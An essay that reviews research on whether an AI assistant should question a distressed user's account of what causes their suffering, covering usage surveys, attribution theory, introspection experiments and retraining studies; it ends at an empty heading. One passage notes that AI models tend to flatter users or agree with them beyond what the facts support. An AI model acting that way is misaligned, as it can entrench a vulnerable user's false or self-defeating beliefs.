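# Should an AI assistant question a user's explanation of their own suffering?

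## What is in question when someone explains their own suffering?

People in distress often say what they think is causing it, such as their own stupidity, a partner, a brain disorder or an unjust employer. Their account of the cause is a self-explanation. Friends, relatives, doctors and therapists have long heard such accounts. Many people now also type them to an AI assistant, a conversational program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that runs on a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to write replies).

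The assistant can agree with the person's explanation, ask about it, dispute it or pass over it, and the choice may affect how the person understands their trouble. Psychologists and doctors have tried for decades to change how people explain failure, pain and depression, with mixed results. Philosophers have argued about who knows enough to correct another person's explanation, and who has the right to. Research on how AI assistants respond to these explanations is much more recent.

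### How many people turn to AI for emotional support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support differ widely, mostly because researchers ask different groups different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), based on the same February survey, reports that the share using them for emotional support falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over.

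A week later KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, asked 1,343 adults whether they had sought information or advice about their mental health from AI in the past year, and 16% said yes. Some of them had looked up symptoms or compared treatments. Only 9% of all adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion, which is the use most likely to include explaining their own suffering. That figure is close to Pew's 10%.

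Higher estimates usually depend on who was sampled or how broadly use was defined. In *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Stade, Tait and colleagues (2026) found that 24% of the US adults they surveyed used language models for mental health. Their sample probably contained too many keen adopters of technology, and after a conservative correction they estimated 13 to 17 million people, roughly 5 to 6% of US adults. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but that category included companionship and social interaction, and only 8% did so weekly. *Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts, found 31% but counted only regular users of the technology.

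In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They estimated that 19.2% of Americans in this age group, about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Their previous survey found 13.1%, but its question was worded slightly differently, which may explain part of the increase.

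Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, gathered 19 such sources and put the overall share at about 27% of AI users, though published claims range from 3% to 70%. Polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, and the other online polls averaged 35.8%. Some of the spread comes from counting different things. The AI company Anthropic's figure of 2.9% is a share of conversations with its model Claude, so it is weak evidence of how many people ever have such a conversation. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a survey in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had sought such help, compared with almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

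### The parts of a disclosure

Suppose a woman writes to an assistant: "I feel awful. My boyfriend has cancelled dinner three times this month. He does it because he doesn't care about me. It's a rotten way to treat someone. Should I leave him?" Her message contains, in order, a feeling, some events, a causal explanation, a moral judgement and a request. Most real messages combine these in a sentence or two, but they are still different kinds of claim, and she has different grounds for each.

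She is the best witness to her own feeling. She also knows about the cancelled dinners at first hand, while the assistant has only her report of them. But her causal explanation concerns what went on in her boyfriend's mind, which neither she nor the assistant can observe. The moral judgement depends partly on the causal explanation, because cancelling to look after a sick parent is a different act from cancelling out of indifference.

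An assistant can therefore accept her feeling without taking a position on its cause. Validation means telling a person that their feeling is understandable, while endorsement means agreeing with their causal or moral account of what happened. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to score AI replies and includes graded samples. "Given how that unfolded, it makes sense that you'd feel frustrated" is validation, while "They clearly don't respect you" is endorsement because it states somebody else's attitude as a known fact. Repeating the user's theory does not count as endorsement if the reply marks it as the user's view. Across nearly 9,000 AI replies, the amount of endorsement was almost unrelated to the amount of comfort.

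Chi and colleagues also distinguish causal agreement from moral agreement. They class "That was unfair" as a moral judgement, and treat it as a claim about causes only if the reply also asserts an uncertain fact or motive.

Some words make it harder to separate a feeling from a claim about its cause. Someone who says they feel "hurt" or "sad" is describing a state, while someone who says "betrayed", "abandoned" or "manipulated" is also accusing another person of causing it. One of the sample replies that Chi and colleagues grade highest for validation suggests "a deeper feeling of betrayal" to a user who had not mentioned one. A reply like that may be perceptive, but it also gives the user part of an account of what the other person did.

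The user's request determines what kind of reply is welcome. Some users ask for their explanation to be examined, while many others want to be heard. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports a survey of where people went for help after a well-being chatbot left the market. The 157 respondents who named general-purpose AI among their sources of support could give several uses for it: 77% wanted advice or problem-solving, 55% wanted to vent or feel heard, and 37% wanted coping tools, which included help with seeing things differently.

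How absolute an explanation sounds may also depend on what the person wants. Chi and colleagues compared 178,858 posts by 14,040 Reddit users who had written in both venting and advice forums. The same people used more all-or-nothing language when venting (a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation) and more tentative language when asking for advice. People may vent about worse things than they seek advice on, which could explain some of the difference. Still, an "always" or a "never" from someone who is venting is weak evidence of a settled belief.

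### Four dimensions of a cause

To make an attribution is to assign a cause to an event. Psychologists classify attributions along four dimensions, which a failed mathematics exam can illustrate.

- Internal or external: "I didn't understand the material" places the cause in the speaker, "the teacher never covered it" outside.
- Stable or passing: "I have no head for numbers" names something that will still be there next year. "I had a fever that day" does not.
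- Global or specific: "I'm no good at anything" reaches across a whole life, while "I'm weak at trigonometry" stays inside one topic.
- Controllable or not: the student could have avoided "I started revising two days before", but could do nothing about "they made the paper harder this year".

Causes can match on one dimension and differ on another. Low ability and late revision are both internal causes, but a student has more control over when they start revising than over their ability. Attribution retraining depends on that difference, because it teaches people to explain setbacks by causes that can change or be controlled. An influential theory links internal, stable and global explanations of bad events to depression.

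The dimensions describe what kind of cause a person has named. They don't show whether the explanation is true, because a cause of any kind may be the real one.

### Four running examples

Four statements show how differently a self-explanation can stand to the facts.

| | Statement | Where the cause lies | How long it lasts | How far it reaches | Whether the speaker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
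| A | "I failed because I'm stupid and always will be" | Internal | Stable | Global | No |
| B | "I'm miserable because my partner is a narcissist" | External | Stable | Mainly the relationship | No |
| C | "My depression is a chemical imbalance, so nothing I do matters" | Internal | Stable | Global | No |
| D | "I'm depressed because my employer discriminates against me" | External | Stable while the job lasts | Mainly work | No, though the employer does |

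Example A combines a causal claim with a prediction. Even if the student did lack ability in one subject, that would not show that she lacks it in everything or always will. She also judges herself by using the word "stupid", so her statement is a kind of moral judgement as well as a causal claim.

In Example B, "narcissist" could be an everyday insult or a reference to narcissistic personality disorder, a psychiatric diagnosis that clinicians make after an examination. The assistant has heard one side of the relationship and has never met the other person. The speaker may still be describing real cruelty, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

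In example C, the conclusion does not follow from the biological claim, whatever the chemistry of depression turns out to be. Type 1 diabetes is a failure of the body to make insulin, yet what the patient does each day matters enormously. An assistant could doubt the inference without disputing the biological claim.

In example D, the employer does discriminate, and the discrimination is why the speaker is depressed. D's row in the table looks almost the same as B's. An assistant that doubted explanations because they blame someone else or leave the speaker little control would doubt D as well as B, even though D is true.

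### From listening to disagreeing

Here are five ways an assistant can reply without simply agreeing, ordered by how much the assistant itself claims about the cause. Each comes with a sample reply to example A.

1. Listen. "I'm sorry. Failing hurts, and this one has clearly hit you hard."
2. Ask. "What was the exam like? Were there parts that went better than others?"
3. Give information. "An exam result depends on preparation, sleep and nerves as well as on ability, so a single result is a rough measure of any of them."
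4. Offer an alternative. "Could the way you revised have been part of it? Rereading notes feels productive, but it gives you little practice at answering questions."
5. Disagree. "I don't think you're stupid, and one failed exam doesn't show that you are."

Asking becomes Socratic questioning when the questions lead a person to examine the evidence for a belief themselves. Offering someone a different interpretation of their situation is usually called reframing. If the person adopts that interpretation and feels differently as a result, they have done what psychologists call cognitive reappraisal, which means changing how one interprets a situation in order to change the emotion it produces.

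The order doesn't match how harsh the replies sound. Friends say "you're not stupid" to reassure each other, but it contradicts what the student said, and an assistant that has seen one sentence about her has little basis for it. For the same reason, Chi and colleagues class "You didn't do anything wrong here" as a verdict against the user's own judgement, however kind it may be. The suggestion about revision has a similar weakness. It offers a new explanation, which is more hopeful than hers because she could change the cause, but it may be just as false.

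Asking a question doesn't always keep the assistant neutral either. Chi and colleagues score "Is it possible there might be other reasons they responded that way?" as a mild attempt to change the user's interpretation, even though it offers no alternative explanation. Most users would also take it as a sign of doubt.

### The dilemma

Questioning someone's explanation of their suffering can hurt them. One of the sample replies that Chi and colleagues wrote to show the strongest disagreement is to a person who blames the job market. It begins "Honestly, the market's fine" and goes on to fault the applicants. Someone who has just admitted to being in pain would then hear that they had also misunderstood that pain.

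Questioning can mislead as well. Suppose the partner in example B threatens the speaker and controls her money, and she has left this out. Gently suggesting that he may be under stress would then give her a reason to stay. In example D, a routine doubt could amount to what philosophers call testimonial injustice, which is giving a person's word too little credit because of prejudice about who they are. And if the user only wanted to be heard, an uninvited correction could be criticized as paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choices or thinking for their own good, without their consent. Human helpers also feel the urge to correct what seems wrong in another person's thinking or conduct. Practitioners of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it, call this urge the righting reflex.

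Agreeing with the user carries a different risk. If an assistant tells the student in example A that some people just aren't made for exams, she has one more reason not to sit the next one, and never passing will then seem to prove her right. AI models already tend to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Many people suspect that harm follows. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed US psychologists in April 2026, and 97% believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026), though it is easy to agree that something could happen. The public is more divided. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 36% of US adults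 thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for support with depression, 17% thought the reverse, and a third were unsure. These are opinions about other people's conversations. Young users whom McBain and colleagues surveyed were far more positive about their own, with 91.7% calling the advice somewhat or very helpful. But the researchers warn that such ratings may reflect flattery more than good advice, and people are badly placed to tell the difference when a chatbot has just agreed with their explanation.

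Often nobody else has a chance to notice a mistake. In the same survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it, and KFF found that only 42% of adults who used AI for their mental health later followed up with a professional. An assistant can't avoid the problem by staying silent about causes, either. Someone who writes example C and gets warm sympathy but no comment on the "so" may reasonably conclude that the assistant saw nothing wrong with it.

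## How often are people right about why they suffer?

Nobody can say what percentage of people's explanations for their own suffering are right. A researcher would need to know the real causes to check them, and the causes of a depression or a failing marriage are seldom known. Psychologists have therefore mostly studied smaller matters, where they could introduce a cause themselves and then ask people what had affected them.

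### Experiments with planted causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects the best-known evidence of this kind. One experiment it describes comes fairly close to everyday distress. Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a dummy pill to take before bed on two nights. They told some that it would cause alertness and a racing heart, which are symptoms of insomnia, and told others that it would relax them. People who expected to be aroused reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, supposedly because they blamed the pill rather than their worries for their restlessness. People who expected to relax reported taking 42% longer.

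When asked why their sleep had changed, participants mentioned an exam that had gone well, or trouble with a girlfriend that was clearing up. They left out the one thing the experimenters had varied, and almost all insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it. Participants reported their own sleep times, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in trivial choices. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. People also blamed things that had no detectable effect. Of those who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the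 film.

People sometimes reversed cause and effect. In one experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, looks and mannerisms. They said these traits had made them like him less, but disliking him had lowered their opinion of the traits. Someone who has fallen out with a partner could make the same mistake about the partner's habits.

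### Shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their reactions by working out, usually without noticing, what would plausibly cause them, not by observing the actual causes. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have assumed that people enjoy parties when they like the guests, and checked that none of his enemies came.

If that is right, a stranger who knows the same theories should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had never seen the file said how such details would generally affect their own judgements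 of a person. The researchers could work out the true effects by comparing the ratings of participants who had read a detail with the ratings of those who had not.

The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation at all.

| What participants judged | Their reports and the true effects | Their reports and the observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Her intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
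| Her sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Her flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants and observers were both right about what influenced judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should count. Both groups did badly on the other qualities, and in much the same way, so participants seem to have gained no insight from making the judgements themselves.

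Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the experiments relied on unsuitable statistics. The critics reanalyzed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. The correlations in the table compare group averages, so a participant who says the spilled coffee put her off may be right about herself, even if it made most other participants like the applicant more.

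Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the planted detail may have been only a minor influence, and that people who named something else may have been naming a more important cause. They also conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly, and that the study situations were ones in which they expected people to be wrong. Yet their own predictions about which details would matter were no better than the participants' reports, which should worry anyone who hopes to correct other people's explanations.

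The experiments show that a fluent, sincere explanation can be a guess, but they dealt largely with influences that people had little reason to notice, so they don't show that most explanations of suffering are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. For example, if a stranger hits you, you will know why you dislike him. Being bereaved or fired is more like being hit than like the position of the stockings, because it is a conspicuous and plausible cause of suffering.

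Long-lasting misery usually meets those conditions less well. It may have begun years ago and have a dozen plausible causes. People also tend to look for a cause as large as the effect. The insomniacs blamed stress, or even neurosis, and overlooked hot bedrooms, irregular hours and smoking just before bed.

### Moods from day to day

*Judging the Predictors of One's Own Mood* (Wilson, Laser and Stone, 1982) applied the comparison with strangers to daily mood, which is closer to real unhappiness. Participants recorded their mood each day along with its possible causes, then judged which of those causes had mattered. The researchers could check these judgements against the daily records. If a woman says that her mood depends on sleep, for example, her mood should have been better on the days when she had slept well.

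The researchers also compared the participants' accuracy with that of strangers. A participant who says that seeing friends cheers her up might be right merely because she knows, as everyone does, that friends usually cheer people up. She would have to be more accurate than the strangers to show that she had noticed something about herself in particular.

This design has limits when the question is major distress. A daily record can only identify causes that vary from day to day. A cruel childhood or a chronic illness is present every day, so it would seem unrelated to mood even if it made every day worse. The record could miss the employer's discrimination in example D for the same reason, if it was constant. A link between two daily measures also doesn't show which one caused the other, since a quarrel can be the result of a bad mood as well as its cause. And ordinary ups and downs may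 have different causes from a depression that lasts for months.

People's forecasts of their moods are not very good either. In Totterdell, Parkinson and colleagues' *Forecasting feelings*, thirty people predicted their moods at the start of each day and each week for two weeks. The predictions were better than chance but explained less than 10% of the variation in daily mood, and some people predicted much better than others. Predicting a mood is different from explaining one, but the student in example A does both when she says that she is stupid "and always will be". Since people are poor at predicting their mood even for the coming day, her forecast for the rest of her life deserves little weight.

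### Does depression make people more accurate?

Research on rumination gives us reason to expect depressed people to be worse at explaining their troubles. When people in a low mood ruminate, they think over and over about how they feel and why, without doing anything about it. According to the research Wilson and Dunn (2004) review in *Self-Knowledge*, this draws their attention to the bad parts of the past and leads them to interpret problems in more self-defeating ways. Someone who has spent months asking why they are unhappy may therefore have become surer of their answer without making it more accurate.

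A famous 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson suggested the opposite. They asked students how much control they had over a light, which the students could test over a series of trials by choosing whether to press a button (Venkatesh, 2018, *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*). Depressed students judged their control fairly well, while the others tended to overestimate theirs, according to *Moderately more than you wanted to know depressive realism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The idea that depressed people see their situation more accurately became known as depressive realism.

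That result can be read more simply. A person who always assumes they have no control will be right whenever they have none. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* reports a similar pattern in depressed patients, whose judgements of control were consistently more negative than other people's. Their judgements did look accurate when the outcome was beyond their control, but largely because the patients had applied the wrong rule to poorer information.

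In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the test with improved measures in samples of 246 and 134 people and found no evidence for depressive realism. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports that people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in one sample, while symptoms predicted no particular bias in the other. It adds that it is debatable whether this was a direct replication. Moore said the results had undermined his own belief in the theory (HealthDay, 2022).

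Believing that you control a light is very different from the beliefs people bring to a conversation about their suffering. *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* (2022) tested a more relevant belief, whether other people would want you as a partner in a task. Participants who scored high on depression expected to be chosen less often. The researchers knew how often each person had actually been chosen, and this did not explain the lower expectations. But expectations were almost unrelated to actual popularity across the whole group, so the less depressed participants weren't well informed either. With only 66 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in popularity between more and less depressed participants.

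None of these studies asked depressed people why they were depressed. They don't support the idea that a depressed person's bleak account must be the accurate one. They also don't justify discounting it, because the errors differ between studies and people without depression make many errors too.

### What people say a year later

If people could see the cause of their distress directly, we might expect them to name the same one each time they were asked. *Examining illness perceptions over time* (Reinhold, Trudzik and Brütt, 2024) analysed telephone interviews with 471 adults in Germany who had at least mild depressive symptoms. Interviewers asked them to name the three main causes of their psychological complaints in their own words, then asked again twelve months later.

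Most people blamed their circumstances. In the first interview, 43% named problems in their social environment and 37% named problems at work, while only 4% named a predisposition. Of those who had blamed their social environment, 60% did so again a year later, compared with 57% for work, 50% for something in themselves and 22% for unspecific stress. People gave about two causes each, and on average repeated only one of them.

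A changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that either answer was wrong, because circumstances may have changed. People leave bad jobs, and 19% of the participants had blamed the Covid-19 pandemic, which was new at the time of the first interviews. Some of the change may also come from how the two coders sorted answers into categories, since they did not always agree.

A consistent explanation isn't necessarily right either. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who thinks that stress keeps him awake. He can always find some stress in his life, and he can take his insomnia as proof that there is enough of it. If he sleeps soundly during the most stressful week of his year, he can conclude that the stress must have exhausted him. He could believe this theory for decades without finding anything he would count as evidence against it.

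Reinhold and colleagues found that, at the second interview, people who had been in treatment had between 2.4 and 4.4 times the odds of naming childhood or the parental home as a cause, compared with people who had never had treatment. Those whose treatment had begun before the study were also more likely to name a predisposition, but only 20 people named one, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. Treated people also named slightly more causes, an average of 2.2 compared with 2.0.

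Treatment may give people insight, but therapists and doctors also teach patients what is thought to cause depression, and a patient can learn that theory without it being true of her. Or the difference may have existed before treatment, if people with painful childhoods are more likely to need it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it combined psychotherapy, medication and other care in one measure. Its participants also had mostly mild symptoms, averaging 8.4 on a scale that runs to 27, and the more severely affected were more likely to drop out. Whichever explanation is correct, agreement between a patient and her therapist is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of them may have got the idea from the other.

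### Knowing the facts without seeing the cause

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own history, what they are attending to, what they feel and what they intend, and that they know most of this better than any observer could. But in their view, people can't observe the process by which one of these things produced another. They find it unsurprising that people who know so much about themselves believe they can observe this process too, but they call it a mystery that people are so bad at telling the facts they know from the processes they can't observe.

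The man in example D knows what his manager said to him, when he stopped sleeping and how he feels on Sunday nights. No observer knows all of that. But he has to infer that what his manager said led to the sleeplessness and the Sunday-night feelings, much as a friend would if he told the friend everything. His inference may be very good. If his mood sank within weeks of a new manager's arrival and lifted whenever she was away, his own experience gives him strong evidence.

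People can be the best judges of why they feel something because they know private facts about themselves, even if they have no special access to the cause. Nisbett and Wilson note that someone may know he has an unusual reaction, such as hating to be slapped on the back by strangers. They also expect people to judge better than observers from another subculture, whose theories about what makes people happy or miserable may not fit. In their example, an 18-year-old may correctly say that a loud band made him enjoy a party, while a 40-year-old would expect the band to spoil it.

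An outsider can occasionally do better. Wilson and Dunn cite studies in which friends' judgements of someone's personality predicted that person's behaviour more accurately than the person's own did. But those friends had watched the person for a long time. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, observers who had only a summary did no better than participants, because both relied on the same theories. An assistant that has read three sentences is closer to those observers than to an old friend. If the user's explanation is a plausible guess, the assistant's alternative is probably one too, based on fewer facts.

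### Incomplete is not the same as false

When Reinhold and colleagues first interviewed people about the causes of their suffering, three quarters named at least two kinds of cause, so asking whether people name the right cause is too simple. The whole group gave 131 different causes or combinations, and the most common was given by about 5% of people. The interviewers had asked for three causes, which will have encouraged longer lists, but a quarter of the participants still gave only one.

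An explanation is false if the cause it names was absent or made no difference, and incomplete if other causes also made a difference. Someone who says "I'm depressed because my employer discriminates against me" isn't claiming that nothing else contributed. Suppose the man in example D also lost touch with his friends when he moved for the job. His loneliness may have left him less able to bear the discrimination, and he might have stayed well if either had been absent. It wouldn't count against his explanation if a colleague endured the same treatment without becoming depressed, since the colleague may have had more support at home.

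The partner's behaviour in example B and brain chemistry in example C may likewise each be one cause among several, so someone can add a cause to a person's account without rejecting the one they gave. An assistant that asks the man in example D what else changed that year, rather than whether he is sure about his employer, doesn't challenge his explanation. But adding causes can mislead too. If an assistant lists his sleep, his diet and his lack of exercise next to the discrimination, he may think that they matter equally or that the remedy is mostly up to him, because the list doesn't show how much each cause contributed or who ought to put it right.

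## Does learning to explain setbacks differently relieve distress?

The way a person explains a setback can affect what they expect and do next, whether or not the explanation is true. So a less harsh explanation might make them less unhappy. Psychologists have been testing this idea since the 1970s, mostly on students. Students who learn to explain failure differently have often got better marks, but there is much less evidence that learning to do this makes them or anyone else feel better.

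### How an explanation might lead to depression

Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, set out the theory behind most of this work. They started from experiments in which students heard a loud noise they could not stop. Later, the same students could stop a noise by moving a lever, but they typically sat and listened. Psychologists called this learned helplessness because the students seemed to have learned that their actions made no difference.

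That idea couldn't explain why one person gives up on a single task for an afternoon while another gives up on everything for years. Abramson and colleagues proposed that it depends on how people explain their own helplessness:

1. Nothing the person does affects the outcome.
2. The person notices this.
3. They decide what the cause is.
4. That cause leads them to expect more of the same, or not.
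5. If they do expect it, they stop trying and are slow to notice when their actions begin to work. If they also expect something bad to happen, they become sad.

The last step includes bad events because a lack of control alone doesn't make people sad. Someone who receives $1,000 a month from a trust fund has no control over the payments, but isn't depressed by them.

According to the theory, a stable cause makes helplessness last, a global cause spreads it to other parts of life, and an internal cause lowers self-esteem. In one case from the 1978 paper, which closely resembles example A, a student studies endlessly, hires tutors, fails anyway and concludes that he is stupid. Abramson and colleagues compare him with the father of a child with leukaemia, who comes to believe that nobody could cure it. Both men give up, but only the student thinks less of himself, because he believes his classmates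 could have passed.

The cause in example A is internal, stable and global, so the theory predicts that the student will lose self-respect and will expect to fail next year and in other subjects. If she had blamed a weakness in trigonometry, she might dread the next trigonometry exam but approach history normally. If she had blamed a fever, she might expect to do badly in everything that day but not in the resit.

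In 1989 Abramson, Gerald Metalsky and Lauren Alloy revised this account into hopelessness theory. They argued that people who habitually explain bad events by stable and global causes are more likely to lose hope when something bad happens to them, and that this loss of hope brings on depression. Whether the cause is internal matters less in this version, so an explanation that blames somebody else can be just as dangerous. The speaker in example B would be at risk if she came to believe that any partner would treat her the same way.

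Depressed people do tend to explain failure as the theory describes. Yeo, Zainal and colleagues (2017), in *Success/failure condition influences attribution of control, negative affect, and shame*, gave a memory test to 71 depressed patients and 71 healthy people in Singapore. Some had to memorise five-digit strings, and the researchers told them they had passed. The others had three seconds to memorise each twelve-digit string, and the researchers told them they had failed. Nobody in the second group got all three strings right, so the test's difficulty was an obvious explanation. Healthy people who failed rated the influence of outside factors on their result at a median of 6.5 out of 9, while depressed patients who failed rated it at 3.

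Yet the patients who failed did not report feeling worse afterwards than those who passed. This kind of comparison also can't show whether self-blame causes depression or depression causes self-blame. To find that out, researchers have to change people's explanations and see what happens.

### Early experiments

Carol Dweck published one of the first such experiments in 1975. She chose 12 children aged 8 to 13 whose work got much worse whenever they failed. Half practised only on problems they could solve. The other half sometimes failed, and learned to attribute the failure to too little effort. Afterwards, the children who had only succeeded still did much worse after a failure, while the retrained children did as well as before or better. The sample was very small, and Dweck measured the children's schoolwork rather than their happiness.

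A year later, in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman (1976) gave depressed students unsolvable problems, then tested them on anagrams. The study again measured performance, and the students did better when they blamed their earlier failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence.

Storms and Nisbett's dummy-pill experiment on insomnia did deal with a form of distress. They thought that many insomniacs lay awake, decided they must be neurotic, and worried about it, which made them even less able to sleep. Blaming the pill for their wakefulness might break this cycle.

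Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Kellogg and Baron reported the opposite effect in 1975, although Storms and three colleagues found the original effect again in 1979. Wilson and Linville wrote in *Improving the Academic Performance of College Freshmen* (1982) that attempts to treat depression by changing attributions had also failed, and concluded that the method was "far from proven". They suspected that earlier researchers had tried to change whether people saw a cause as internal or external, when they should have tried to change whether people expected it to last. An insomniac who learns that traffic noise keeps him awake has an external explanation, but the traffic will be there tomorrow. He might worry less if he blamed a cold, which is internal but will pass.

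### The first-year students

Wilson and Linville tested this on 40 first-year students at Duke University who worried about their work, thought they could have done better in their first semester and did not consider themselves much cleverer than their classmates. Half of them, chosen at random, learned that poor grades in the first year are common and usually temporary. They read survey results showing, for example, that 62% of older students had significantly improved their grades since their first semester, and watched videos in which four older students described how their grades had risen. The survey was real, but the researchers had made up the grades reported in the videos.

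The researchers gave participants facts about other students and left them to draw their own conclusions about why their own marks were poor. They deliberately avoided blaming a lack of effort, because that might have made students feel guilty or ashamed.

A year later, one of the 20 students who received this information had left college, compared with five of the 20 who didn't receive it. Among those who stayed and let the researchers see their transcripts, average grades rose by 0.34 points on a four-point scale in the informed group and fell by 0.05 in the other group.

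In 1984, Jack Block and Keith Lanning challenged the study in *Attribution Therapy Requestioned*, a secondary analysis of its data. In the original figures, the informed students started with lower grades, an average of 2.58 compared with 2.87. They rose to about 2.92, while the other group ended at about 2.82. The two groups therefore finished only 0.10 points apart, and most of the difference in improvement came from where they had started. Unusually low marks tend to rise at the next measurement, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Wilson and Linville thought this an unlikely explanation because the difference in starting grades was not statistically significant, but they admitted they could not rule it out. The difference in dropout rates depends on only six students.

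Later experiments make the effect on grades more believable. Wilson and Linville ran two more, and when they combined all three in 1985, the improvement was still significant, at 0.41 points for men and 0.13 for women. Wilson, Damiani and Shelton reviewed these and later trials by other researchers in *Improving the Academic Performance of College Students with Brief Attributional Interventions* (2002). They found that a single session had repeatedly improved students' test results or grades, and that no other study had found this difference between men and women. *Attribution-Based Treatment Interventions in Some Achievement Settings*, a later review chapter, also concludes that retraining helps students cope with competitive courses.

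There were a few signs of harm. In one experiment, retrained students who then watched a dull lecturer did worse on a test than students who had watched him without retraining. In another, African American students who worried little got slightly lower grades after the intervention. Wilson and colleagues suspect the first result was a fluke, and the second involved only six students in each group. But perhaps students who weren't blaming themselves had little to gain from a message meant to stop self-blame.

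The original study offers little evidence that the message relieved distress. The message did not improve students' mood. Immediately afterwards, students who had received it were less pleased with how their first year was going than those who had not (an average of 3.65 out of 7, compared with 4.85), perhaps because it had reminded them of their problems.

Half of the students in each group had also listed reasons why grades might improve after the first year. These students were in a better mood than the others that day, but the difference had disappeared a week later, and the exercise had no detectable effect on grades or dropout. The information that seemed to improve grades didn't improve mood.

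### One session against self-blame

*Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms* (Norbury, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful recent test of whether people can learn to blame themselves less. The participants were adults in Britain recruited through a research website. Most were not in severe distress, but many had symptoms of depression or social anxiety.

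Participants imagined 32 everyday events, half of them good and half bad, and chose the most likely of four explanations for each. In one, they found out that a friend had spoken badly of them behind their back. These were the options:

- "Deep down, my friends don't really like me" (internal and global).
- "I probably did something recently to annoy them" (internal and specific).
- "Everyone has bad things said about them sometimes" (external and global).
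- "My friend was probably just in a bad mood and letting off steam" (external and specific).

The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of two sets of online worksheets. The first set used cognitive restructuring, the part of cognitive therapy in which people learn to examine and revise their interpretations. It included an explanation that interpretations affect feelings, and exercises in telling helpful explanations from unhelpful ones and thinking of alternative explanations for recent events in people's own lives. The control worksheets came from emotion-focused therapy. They were about as long, interactive and personal, but they didn't connect feelings with interpretations or include any practice in reinterpreting events. Everyone then did a second version of the task.

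People who had practised restructuring blamed themselves less for the bad events, first in a sample of 100 people and again in a second sample of 100.

They then ran a crossover study to see whether any exercise taken from therapy would have the same effect. They compared restructuring with goal setting, and randomly assigned people to either the task about explanations or a game in which players decided how much effort a reward was worth. Goal setting, but not restructuring, made people more willing to make an effort in the game. Among the 208 people who did the task about explanations, restructuring reduced self-blame compared with goal setting and made people more likely to give themselves credit for good events.

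The table shows how much restructuring changed people's tendency to blame themselves for bad events. The numbers are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not percentages. Under that model, there is a 90% probability that the true effect lies within the interval.

| Sample | Comparison | People | Change in self-blame | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Emotion worksheets | 100 | −0.56 | −0.81 to −0.32 |
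| Second | Emotion worksheets | 100 | −0.34 | −0.56 to −0.12 |
| Crossover | Goal setting | 208 | −0.28 | −0.40 to −0.15 |

This is good evidence that a short exercise can change which explanations people choose, at least for a few minutes. It is not evidence of recovery, because the study lasted one session and Norbury and colleagues did not measure changes in symptoms. They also warn that the effects may be inflated, because the restructuring worksheets resembled the task more closely than the control worksheets did. Some participants may simply have learned which answers the researchers preferred.

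The exercise also had no reliable effect on global explanations, and the task didn't measure stable ones. Those are the two dimensions that matter most in hopelessness theory. A student might stop calling herself stupid and instead say the whole education system is against people like her. She would blame herself less but could be just as hopeless.

Participants didn't become more accurate either, because the events were imagined and had no true cause. With a real friend, the cause could be the friend's bad mood or something the participant did to annoy them.

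### Small trials with patients

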